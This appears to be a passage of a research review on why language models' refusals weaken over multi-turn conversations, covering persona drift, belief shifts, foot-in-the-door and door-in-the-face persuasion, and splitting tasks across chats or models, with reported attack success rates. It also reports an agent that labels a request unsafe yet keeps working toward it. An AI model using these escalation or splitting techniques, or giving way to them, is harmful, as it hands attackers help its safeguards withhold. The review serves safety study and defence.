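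Other behavioural studies include cases where the danger was visible. In *TAF-MED*, where users stated their plan to treat themselves, even the steadiest model, Grok 4.3, later gave unsafe guidance in 24.4% of the conversations it had begun safely. Hidden intent can't explain these failures, though the models may have judged the medical advice to be harmless. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes a clearer separation between judgement and action. In most of its cases, an agent correctly wrote that a request was unsafe, but later began inspecting files or taking other steps towards fulfilling it. According to the paper, this happened because the refusal did not stop the agent's planning.

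The Crescendo conversations give some support to the attitude-altering slope, because the same answer produced different internal states depending on the earlier turns. The slope explains much less about agents that write that they recognise the danger and continue anyway.

### Drift without an attacker

If context can change a model's assessments, ordinary conversations should sometimes change them too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a related change in the character a model adopts. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They then subtracted the models' average internal state in these roles from their average state in their normal role, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A high score on this axis means the model is close to its usual assistant persona.

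Another model then played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. No one had instructed the simulated users to attempt a jailbreak. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern appeared in all three models and with three different models playing the user.

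Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends more on the latest user message than on the model's previous position. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. The earlier conversation still has an indirect influence, because it shapes what the user says next.

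In one of their case studies, the drift reversed. A user told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and at first it gave unethical advice. Practical questions and requests for explanations then moved it back towards the assistant persona. When the user made another harmful request, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, after consistently complying before.

The model was also more likely to give harmful answers after it moved away from the assistant persona. The researchers paired the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The model's position on the axis after the opening turn correlated with its rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself also mattered, since the model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an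 angel, even though both roles are about equally far from the assistant.

To test whether the position on the axis causes harmful answers, Lu and colleagues set a floor under it. With v as an axis of length one and τ as the floor, they changed the internal state h to

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

If the score h·v is 2 and the floor is 5, the change adds 3v and raises the score to 5. Scores already above the floor stay the same. On persona jailbreak prompts, the change cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it concerns persona jailbreaks rather than repeated small requests. The models were also smaller than leading commercial ones and did not use step-by-step reasoning.

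Persona drift probably does not explain the film chatbot's disclosure. The visitor asked ordinary questions about a plot, and practical or explanatory questions tended to keep the models in their assistant role. An attack that builds on factual questions, as Crescendo often does, could therefore succeed while the model stays in that role.

The chatbot might instead lose track of its instruction. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models keep to a persona less faithfully after a few turns because they give less weight to the instructions at the start of the context. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes that that work found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, talked to a copy of itself. The chatbot could then give spoilers because the rule against them had less influence on its replies, even if its attitude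 to spoilers hadn't changed.

### Shifts in stated beliefs

Researchers can also ask a model directly for its view before and after a conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, did this with 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about whether to grant a potentially unsafe request. In between, the model either debated the subject with another model or faced ten rounds of one-sided persuasion. In separate tests, it read long political texts or did its own research and then answered survey questions on political issues.

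The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed. The persuasion column covers information-based arguments, one of five techniques in the study.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

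Grok 4, which was included only in the reading and research tests, changed 27.2% of its stated beliefs after reading. Some answers may change by chance when researchers ask a question twice, but GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated beliefs after research, which suggests that chance contributes little to its figures on political questions. The larger shifts after debate and persuasion concern different questions, so they need their own baseline for chance.

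Two models disagreed on each safety question at the start, with one accepting the request and the other refusing. These are borderline cases, where Volokh's account predicts the greatest change and even a small shift is easy to see. The high percentages therefore don't show that persuasion would work as well on a request that every model firmly refuses.

Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour, such as which tool a model chose to complete a task. After debate, GPT-5 changed its behaviour in 40.6% of cases, less often than its stated beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behaviour more often (40.0%) than its stated beliefs (24.9%). Under persuasion, stated beliefs changed early and then settled, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A model's answer to "Is this request acceptable?" is therefore an imperfect guide to whether it will grant the request. If its behaviour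 changes more than its answers to such questions, the attitude change measured by those answers can't fully explain the change in behaviour.

### Long conversations and deployed products

Most of these experiments end after 10 or 15 turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) followed three open models for up to 51 replies each. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful goals, and a separate model classified each reply as safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and goal, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. The range fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the fifty-first.

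These rates are for individual replies at a given point, so they don't fall just because a longer conversation offers more tries. In some of the later stretches, the user's messages also became milder while the replies kept getting less safe. This suggests that the replies depended on the history as well as the latest message, unlike the pattern Lu and colleagues found for personas. Salmani and Lewis warn that a mildly worded message can still pursue a harmful goal. Once the model has given an unsafe answer, a request to continue may be enough to get another. The results therefore can't separate a change in how the model judges requests from the effect of its own earlier answers.

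OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), a post about users in distress. A news report, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, quotes the company as writing that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. The statement is important because OpenAI can observe far more real conversations than outside researchers can. However, OpenAI gives no rates in the quoted passage and doesn't say whether length, subject or the user's persistence causes the problem.

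In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced changes meant to detect risks that emerge over time. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. In such cases, earlier turns should make the model more cautious, because a remark that seems harmless alone can be alarming given what the user said before. Training a model to ignore earlier turns would remove that warning along with any harmful influence.

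In July 2026, OpenAI described unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed in an internal model working alone for long periods. According to IT Brief UK, the company changed the model's training after finding that it retained instructions less reliably during long runs. This failure resembles a system prompt losing influence more than a change of attitude, and it can occur when there is no user in the conversation to persuade the model.

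## Does granting one request commit the model to the next?

Suppose the film chatbot has told a visitor how the story ends for one suspect, and the visitor now asks about another. In an equality slope, the chatbot's standard for spoilers is as strict as before, but refusing now looks arbitrary because it answered the first question.

The chatbot could arrive at the second answer in several ways. It might treat its earlier answer as a precedent, as a court does. If so, the reason for the earlier answer should matter, but not who gave it, since courts also follow rulings by other judges. If the first suspect leaves town in the opening scene, revealing his fate spoils nothing, so that answer is no precedent for revealing the fate of someone who appears in the last act.

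The chatbot might instead act to stay consistent with itself, which psychologists call commitment in people. If so, the earlier answer should have much less effect when it came from another assistant.

Alternatively, the chatbot may only be continuing a pattern in the text, as in the many-shot attacks described by Anil and colleagues. It could do this without having a reason to comply or inferring anything about who wrote the text, and the effect should grow with the number of examples.

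Each of these readings also applies to refusals. An earlier "no" can set a precedent, commit the model to a position or start a pattern, so refusals offer a second way to test the readings.

### The foot in the door

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments on commitment in 1966. In one, they phoned women in California and asked a few questions about household soaps. Three days later, they asked the same women to let five or six men spend two hours in their homes listing the products there. About 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who received only the large request. The foot-in-the-door technique uses this effect by making a small request before a larger one.

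In a second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly road-safety sign on the front lawn. Only 17% of people agreed without an earlier request, but 76% did if they had already accepted a small road-safety sign. Nearly half agreed if they had instead signed a petition to keep California beautiful, even though the cause and the person asking were both different.

Precedent doesn't easily explain the petition result, because signing a petition has little in common with displaying a huge sign. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree once begin to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. If this self-consistency explanation is right, a small "yes" should also make people more likely to agree to very different requests.

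Later reviews that pooled many experiments found a much smaller average effect, with a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one. If half of all participants agree, a correlation of 0.15 means about 57.5% agree after a small request and 42.5% without one.

### After a small "yes"

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested commitment and six other principles of persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. The principles come from a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who took part in the study. Every conversation ended with a request for instructions to make one of six regulated chemicals.

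For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not. They ran every combination of three models, six chemicals, seven principles and two prompts 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Average compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

| Principle | What the persuasive version used | Control | With the principle | Rise in points |
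|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A milder request of the same kind, already granted | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | Other people doing the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | An expert | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | Little time left | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model | 24% | 31% | 7 |

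Commitment accounted for about a third of the total rise, and the other six principles raised compliance by an average of about 12 points. Meincke and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle. The principles also had different baselines, with control rates ranging from 19% to 57%.

The study deliberately used borderline requests. The researchers ran a pilot to find chemicals that the models sometimes refused to explain and sometimes explained, and chose the six from that group. The results are therefore weak evidence about requests that models firmly refuse. The rates also include partial answers. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the 35.3% counts conversations in which the models complied "in some capacity", and that the researchers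 used only English prompts.

The main difficulty in choosing between the three readings is the control. In the example Meincke and colleagues give for commitment, the control is the target request with nothing before it. The persuasive version adds an earlier exchange, so the comparison can't show whether the model's "yes" in that exchange mattered or whether any conversation on the subject would have had the same effect.

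According to a later study by Til Jordan, the earlier "yes" was also scripted by the researchers, not written by the model. A person would know the difference, but to a language model, a scripted reply differs from a genuine one only in its wording and in how likely the model would have been to produce it. The result shows that a model doesn't need to have made the earlier choice to be influenced by it, but not whether the model treats the text as its own.

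The same team found an even larger effect in a preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025). GPT-4o mini agreed to call the user a mildly rude name in 19% of conversations when asked directly, and in 100% when it had just used a milder one. The two requests are nearly identical, so any of the three readings would predict a strong effect.

Longer series of small requests give less uniform results. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) sent the same final request with and without the four preceding exchanges. Including those exchanges changed the success rate by between −10.6 and +32.8 points, depending on the model and the type of content.

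### Asking for too much first

The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order. The requester asks for something large, is refused, then asks for less. In the original 1975 field experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, agreement to the smaller request rose from 16.7% to 50.0%. The average effect across later human studies is small; one review found an odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise a 30% chance of agreement to about 38%.

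Commitment seems to predict the opposite, since someone who has just refused should refuse again. Psychologists still disagree about why the technique works. The requester's concession may create pressure to concede in return, or the second request may look modest beside the first, much like the mid-priced camera in Volokh's example of extremeness aversion.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the technique on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 60 constructed questions. Each small request was for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions, such as advertising agencies. The large request was to rank every member of the class, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.

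Every conversation ended with the same small request. In one condition, nothing came before it. In the others, the model first answered a harmless factual question about the same class of institution, or received the large version of either the same question or one on an unrelated topic. The model's reply to that first message stayed in the context. Jordan ran each question ten times per condition and counted an answer as compliance only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as compliance.

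The table gives the percentage of small requests each model granted. The figures for unrelated refusals come from a separate run. That run also repeated the first and last conditions, and its results for them were within about two percentage points of those shown.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After a related refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 44.0 | 65.8 |
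| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 37.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 35.3 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 12.0 |

After the models refused the larger request, compliance with the smaller one rose by 36.5 points on Opus 5 and fell by 23.0 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two models had granted it at similar rates when asked directly. Compliance also rose on three other Anthropic models and fell on Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 sol. The changes on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were small enough to be due to chance. The effect was not consistently positive or negative among larger or newer models.

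### Why a harmless "yes" made things worse

The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. This is hard to reconcile with a general habit of agreeing, because the models became less likely to answer a question after answering another on the same subject. The toy model in the section on vague boundaries can't produce this result either, because granting a request of severity 0 leaves the limit at 3 whatever the value of k.

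Both studies tested Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Meincke and colleagues found that all seven principles, including commitment, raised compliance in each model, whereas Jordan's harmless question lowered it in each. The commitment test began with a milder request of the same kind as the target. Jordan's opening question shared only the target's subject, since it asked for facts about what advertising agencies do and the target was a request to criticise one.

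The comparison suggests that agreeing to one request makes a model more likely to agree to similar requests, but not to requests in general. This fits precedent and pattern continuation better than the broad change of self-image that Freedman and Fraser proposed. After a neutral, factual answer, a harsh opinion would break both the precedent and the pattern. However, the two studies used very different requests, and when Jordan used requests from public benchmarks, the harmless question had no effect or a slightly positive one instead of a negative one.

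The result also means that the conclusions of other experiments may depend on their choice of baseline. The door-in-the-face technique lowered Haiku 4.5's compliance to 13.8%, 16 points below the cold request. If Jordan had instead used conversations with a harmless opening as the baseline, where compliance was 0.3%, the technique would have appeared to work.

### Was the larger request really refused?

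On Opus 5, part of the gain has a simpler explanation. The two judges agreed that it had fully refused the larger request in only 57.5% of conversations. In many of the others, it gave part of the ranking, which could already contain the opinion that the smaller request asked for. Opus 5 granted the smaller request 42.3% of the time after a full refusal and in 97.0% to 98.3% of the remaining cases. Taking 97.5% for those cases, the overall rate is

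0.575 × 42.3% + 0.425 × 97.5% ≈ 65.8%.

Many of the successes therefore followed an incomplete refusal, and some look more like a foot in the door. But this doesn't explain the whole gain. When Jordan kept only the conversations with a full refusal and compared them with direct requests for the same opinions, compliance still rose by 33.7 points, or by 27.0 if every conversation counted equally. These figures are less reliable than the main comparison because selecting conversations by what the model did in them can introduce bias.

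The models could also have reacted to the tactic itself. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, "compliance rates plummet". In Jordan's experiment, none of the 5,400 replies to the smaller request mentioned a tactic, so this does not seem to explain the losses there, although a model might react to a tactic without mentioning it.

### What does a refusal cover?

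All nine models complied more often after a related refusal than after an unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the difference was statistically significant for seven of them. This counts against a simple form of precedent, in which a model repeats its decision on the most similar earlier request. If it did, refusing to rank advertising agencies should make it less willing to criticise an advertising agency than refusing to rank airlines would.

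Jordan explains the pattern by the reason the chatbot gave for its earlier refusal. Suppose a visitor asks the film chatbot for an objectively correct ranking of the cast's performances, and it declines because no such ranking exists. If the visitor then asks which performance it liked least, the chatbot can answer without contradicting itself, because its reason applied only to objective rankings. But suppose the visitor asks for a full account of the last act, and the chatbot declines because that would spoil the film. If the visitor then asks for just the murderer's name, the request is smaller, but answering it would still spoil the film.

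On this view, a model maintains a refusal only where its reasons for refusing apply. The refusals of Jordan's constructed questions are consistent with the cast ranking case. When asked directly for the smaller opinion, Opus 5 had mostly declined, saying it would only be guessing. Two model coders agreed on that description for 53 of the 60 questions. Much of that objection doesn't apply to a request for a modest, personal guess.

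The technique did much worse on requests from public benchmarks. Jordan selected requests that a given model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and tested 399 combinations of model and request across six models. No model showed a statistically significant increase in compliance. The largest increase was 4.0 points, on GPT-5 mini. Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points, but that could be chance because the model was tested on only 30 requests.

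Most refused benchmark requests asked for something a person could use, such as instructions, code or a message to send. A shorter version of the same thing still falls under the original refusal. To test whether the type of output mattered, Jordan rewrote 265 such requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests in all four tries, compared with about 29 expected if rewriting had made no difference. The type of output evidently mattered a great deal, but the experiment involved no earlier refusal, so it doesn't show that models apply past refusals according to their stated reasons.

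The scope explanation has other weaknesses. All 60 constructed questions belong to one family, and a model wrote most of them in English to a set template. Jordan had predicted that Opus 5 would give way on refusals based on lack of knowledge but not on those based on principle. The coders did not agree on any refusals of the second kind, so the two kinds could not be compared.

The advantage of related over unrelated refusals could also have more than one explanation. An incomplete refusal on the same topic may already contain the answer, which a refusal on another topic can't. The unrelated condition also changed the subject, and Jordan did not include a harmless question on an unrelated topic to show how much that change matters.

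Finally, scope can't explain why a refusal on a different topic had opposite effects on different models. Such a refusal raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5, but lowered it by 11.8 to 30.5 points on five others. The rise in the two Opus models may be a contrast effect, in which a modest request seems more acceptable after an extreme one, rather than a matter of consistency. Pattern continuation fits the drop in the other five models, but not the rise in the two Opus models.

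### Conversations that begin with a refusal

An opening refusal is probably a serious obstacle for an attacker. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, ran automated five-turn attacks on six models in seven languages. The average attack success rate was 54.7%, but it was only 6.64% in the 29% of conversations where the model refused at the first turn.

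The 54.7% includes the conversations that began with a refusal. If s is the success rate in the other 71%, then

0.29 × 6.64% + 0.71 × s = 54.7%,

which gives s ≈ 74%. The contrast is therefore between roughly 74% and 7%. Singhania and colleagues suggest that an attacker finds it harder to recover from a refusal because it stays in the context for the rest of the conversation.

But models tend to refuse the most blatant requests, so the refusals were not randomly assigned. The refusal rate was 49% for a public set of direct questions and 12% for openings people wrote to start a conversation. The most blatant requests would probably have done badly at later turns too, so a large gap would appear even if deleting the refusal from the context made no difference.

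The study widens the gap further by counting a conversation as a success if any reply in it is unsafe, including the first. In English, 23.6% of attacks had succeeded by the first reply and 40.9% by the fifth, so more than half of the successes came at the first turn. Conversations that open with a refusal cannot be among those first-turn successes. A fairer comparison would leave out conversations that succeeded at the first turn and match the rest by the severity of the opening request.

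Jordan's experiment is better evidence of cause because it compared the same small request with and without an earlier refusal. An unrelated refusal reduced compliance on five of nine models, so a refusal in the context can have the effect that Singhania and colleagues describe, though the change of subject may have contributed. The size of that effect in their attacks is unknown.

If refusals make later refusals more likely, an early refusal partly protects a model from being worn down. A gradual attack avoids triggering one. The film visitor who opens with remarks about the plot ends up with a conversation that contains a series of helpful answers and no refusals.

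### Does it matter whose answer it was?

Self-consistency can explain the model's compliance only if the model treats some of the text in its context as its own. Bullwinkel and colleagues found nearly identical harm scores without speaker labels, which favours pattern continuation as the explanation. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that some chat models have an internal marker for their own messages, but twelve of the models tested do not. Any effect of authorship may therefore vary between models.

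Studies of factual questions give more support to self-consistency. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice attributed to another model and asked for a final answer. They left the model's first answer visible in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others.

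The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. When advised to choose the other option, it changed its answer in 85.0% and 39.2% of cases, respectively. The preference for the visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model, which fits self-consistency but not pattern continuation.

An earlier answer influenced the model much less when it was plainly wrong, so the model was not simply copying. In a version with very easy questions about odd and even numbers, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model then abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they displayed its real answer. A scripted "yes" to a request that the model would firmly refuse may also have less influence, though nobody has tested this by varying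 how objectionable the scripted answer is.

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed each of seven models an argument for a wrong option after it had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. A second version of the prompt added only a sentence saying that the model had produced this argument in an earlier session. That sentence made all seven models more likely to switch to the wrong answer, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B, which already switched 97.3% of the time, to 18.7 points on Qwen3.5-4B. On GPT-5.1, the rate rose from 23.4% to 30.4%.

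So the label on an argument can matter even when the argument stays the same. The models may have taken the label as evidence that the argument came from a competent source. The result doesn't show that they preferred to be consistent, because they gave up an answer from the current conversation for an argument supposedly from an earlier one. Neither study involved refusals. A model has a reason to trust its earlier work on a question with a correct answer, but it may not have that reason when deciding what to reveal.

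### Separating the three readings

For refusals, pattern continuation currently has the broadest support. It explains why many examples of compliance work better than a few, why removing the speaker labels makes little difference, and why one refusal often leads to another. It can't explain the gains on the Opus models, and its simplest form doesn't predict that a related refusal does less harm than an unrelated one. Precedent fits that result if the model considers the reason for its earlier decision, but the evidence comes from one set of questions and could have other explanations. The evidence for self-consistency is good on factual questions and weak on refusals.

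An experiment could separate them by keeping the final request fixed and changing one feature of the exchange before it. The first reply would reveal one suspect's fate in the same words each time, but it would come from the film chatbot in some conversations and from a different assistant in others. The reply might also say that the answer spoils nothing because this suspect leaves in the opening scene. The visitor would then ask about a suspect whose fate is revealed in the last act, so the stated reason would not apply.

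This table gives the predictions. The baseline for each row is a single earlier answer that has no explanation and appears as the chatbot's own.

| Change to the earlier exchange | Precedent | Self-consistency | Pattern continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another assistant gives the answer | Little change | Effect mostly disappears | Little change |
| The answer includes a reason that excludes the next request | Effect mostly disappears | Effect weakens, because a refusal would be consistent | Little change |
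| The chatbot gives many similar answers | Little change after the first few | Little change after the first few | Effect keeps growing |

The researchers would run the same comparisons with an earlier refusal in place of the answer. They would also need to test the final request with no earlier conversation, and after harmless questions on related and unrelated topics, with an equal number of tries in every condition. To rule out attitude change, they could ask the model, in separate copies of each conversation, how much the final answer would spoil.

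The experiment would need many different questions because models' responses varied widely between questions. With ten tries per question on Opus 5, Jordan estimated the effect to within about 19 points using 10 questions and about 9 points using 60. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting an authorship effect of 7 points, the average in *Who Flips?*, would take more than 90 questions.

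## Do earlier answers make the remaining request smaller?

Once the film chatbot has told a visitor that four of the five suspects are innocent, the visitor can work out who the murderer is. The chatbot can therefore give away the ending even if it applies the same standard to every message and treats none of its answers as a precedent. This is a cost-lowering slope, because the earlier answers make the last step easier, as the gun register does in Volokh's example.

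Earlier answers can make the last request smaller in two ways. They can supply some of the material, which leaves less to ask for, and they can give the user text to refer back to. After a long discussion of the last act, "put that in one sentence" asks for the ending without mentioning it. That request looks small, but the response may reveal as much as an answer to the direct question.

Under some written rules for models, the remaining request also becomes smaller once the user has the material. The blogger thezvi writes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that OpenAI's rules restrict hazardous information but allow transformations of it, such as translating text the user supplies. A model applying the same rules to both requests might refuse to write a passage but agree to translate it for someone who already had it, since that person is asking for less.

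### Separate conversations as a test

Within one conversation, earlier answers could both make the remaining request smaller and change the model's judgement, so it is hard to tell the two effects apart. Splitting a task across separate conversations avoids this problem. The user asks for each part in a new chat, with memory features off, and combines the answers elsewhere. The model doesn't see its earlier replies, so they can't make the next request look more innocent, set a precedent or start a pattern. Li and colleagues' survey analyses this kind of attack but doesn't test it.

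Such a test needs a good baseline, because the user may be able to do part of the task without help. Dividing a problem into steps can also make it easier to solve, whether or not the model would have refused the whole. The test also misses requests that refer to earlier text, since a new chat has none. Success across separate chats is therefore evidence that earlier answers make the remaining request smaller, but failure is evidence only that they don't do so by supplying material.

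### How harmless answers add up

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed judging a series of answers by what the user can infer from them, even if no single answer breaks a rule. Their measure compares how strongly the user believes the correct answer to a forbidden question before the series (p₀) and after it (p₁):

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures how much the belief has grown. Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to users who end up fairly sure. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but with base-2 logarithms, the first counts as 0.03 bits of leakage and the second as 2.85.

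Suppose a visitor to the film chatbot starts with no idea which of the five suspects is guilty, and the chatbot truthfully clears the innocent ones.

| Suspects cleared | Visitor's belief in the correct answer | Total leakage (bits) | Added by the latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | – |
| 1 | 25% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 100% | 2.32 | 1.66 |

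Any one of these answers leaks 0.08 bits to someone who knows nothing beforehand. A chatbot that checked each answer as if it were the first would calculate a total leak of 0.32 bits for the four, about a seventh of the true amount. The last answer adds the most information, whichever suspect it clears.

A limit on the total therefore has to allow for what users already know. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if no answer leaks more than ε on average, whatever the user believed beforehand, then k answers leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them. That term is zero if every answer follows from one fixed truth, as in the film. The best-prepared visitor has narrowed the suspects to two, so clearing one leaks 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Four answers can then leak at most 4 bits. This limit is safe but well above the 2.32 bits in the table.

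Keeping the total leakage low makes the chatbot less useful. Glukhov and colleagues describe a defence in which a model sometimes gives its real answer and otherwise returns an empty reply. The probability of a real answer is the leakage allowed per answer divided by the most that one answer could leak. If the cinema chain wants four answers to leak no more than 0.4 bits, each may leak 0.1, so the chatbot can answer only one in ten questions about who is innocent. The same limit applies to a fan who has seen the film and forgotten a scene. A visitor who starts with no information and asks about all four innocent suspects would gain only about 0.04 bits on average, because the rule must also guard against visitors who know much more.

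Glukhov and colleagues also prove a general version of this trade-off. A limit on leakage restricts what honest users can learn when their questions are close to the forbidden one, but restricts them less when an answer can help them without pointing to the forbidden conclusion. For example, "All five suspects have a motive" is useful to a fan but doesn't rule anyone out. In *Slippery Slope June*, The Volokh Conspiracy's serialised version of his article, Volokh describes a similar solution, in which the city with street cameras could buy equipment that doesn't work with face recognition.

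Privacy researchers met the same problem earlier. Even after names were removed from a dataset, a combination of other details could still identify someone when matched with outside information. Later methods added noise so that no person's record had much influence on the results. A chatbot is harder to protect in this way because nobody can list every question whose answer bears on a film's ending, whereas a dataset has a fixed set of columns.

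### Combining models that are each safe

The user can also give different parts of a task to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, point out that many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A strong model will do the difficult part, and a weaker model that refuses less can do the harmful part. In the cinema example, the film chatbot could describe who appears in each scene, and a general chatbot with no rule against spoilers could deduce the culprit.

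Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for computer programs with deliberate security flaws. Llama 2 70B succeeded 2% of the time alone and Claude 3 Opus never did, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. When the task was divided but the same model did both parts, neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time, so the gain came from combining the models. The gain was much smaller with Mixtral 8x7B, which succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus.

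These models are now old, and GPT-4 judged the results, so the percentages are weak evidence about current risk, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable harm without producing a harmful output, because its effect depends on what else people have access to.

### Measurements on newer models

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared splitting with gradual escalation on the same 50 multiple-choice biosecurity questions, chosen because safety-trained models refused them and weak models got them wrong. Each method could call the target model up to 12 times per question. For splitting, a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the smaller questions and worked out the final answer from the replies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

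| Target model | Asked directly | Gradual escalation | Split questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 13.0 | 45.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 20.7 | 41.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 53.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 65.3 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 86.0 | 79.3 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 |

Splitting clearly beat escalation only on GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two models that scored lowest when asked directly. On the others, it did about as well as escalation or slightly worse. This fits the idea that earlier answers make the remaining request smaller, since a model with a strict standard can refuse a request for the whole answer but still provide many of its parts.

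The rise from 1.3% to 45.3% on GPT-5 exaggerates how much the model helped, because a refusal scores zero even though a user without help could still guess. Brown and colleagues report that the weak model scored close to chance by itself, which would be 25% if each question had four options. Against that baseline, the gain was about 20 percentage points, or 26 with a version of the attack that wrote better sub-questions. GPT-5 also answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions, so its refusals still blocked many of them.

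Brown and colleagues also tested whether splitting helped only because it broke the reasoning into steps. Splitting lowered accuracy on related questions that the target model was willing to answer, so the gain on the refused questions came from getting answers the model would otherwise have withheld.

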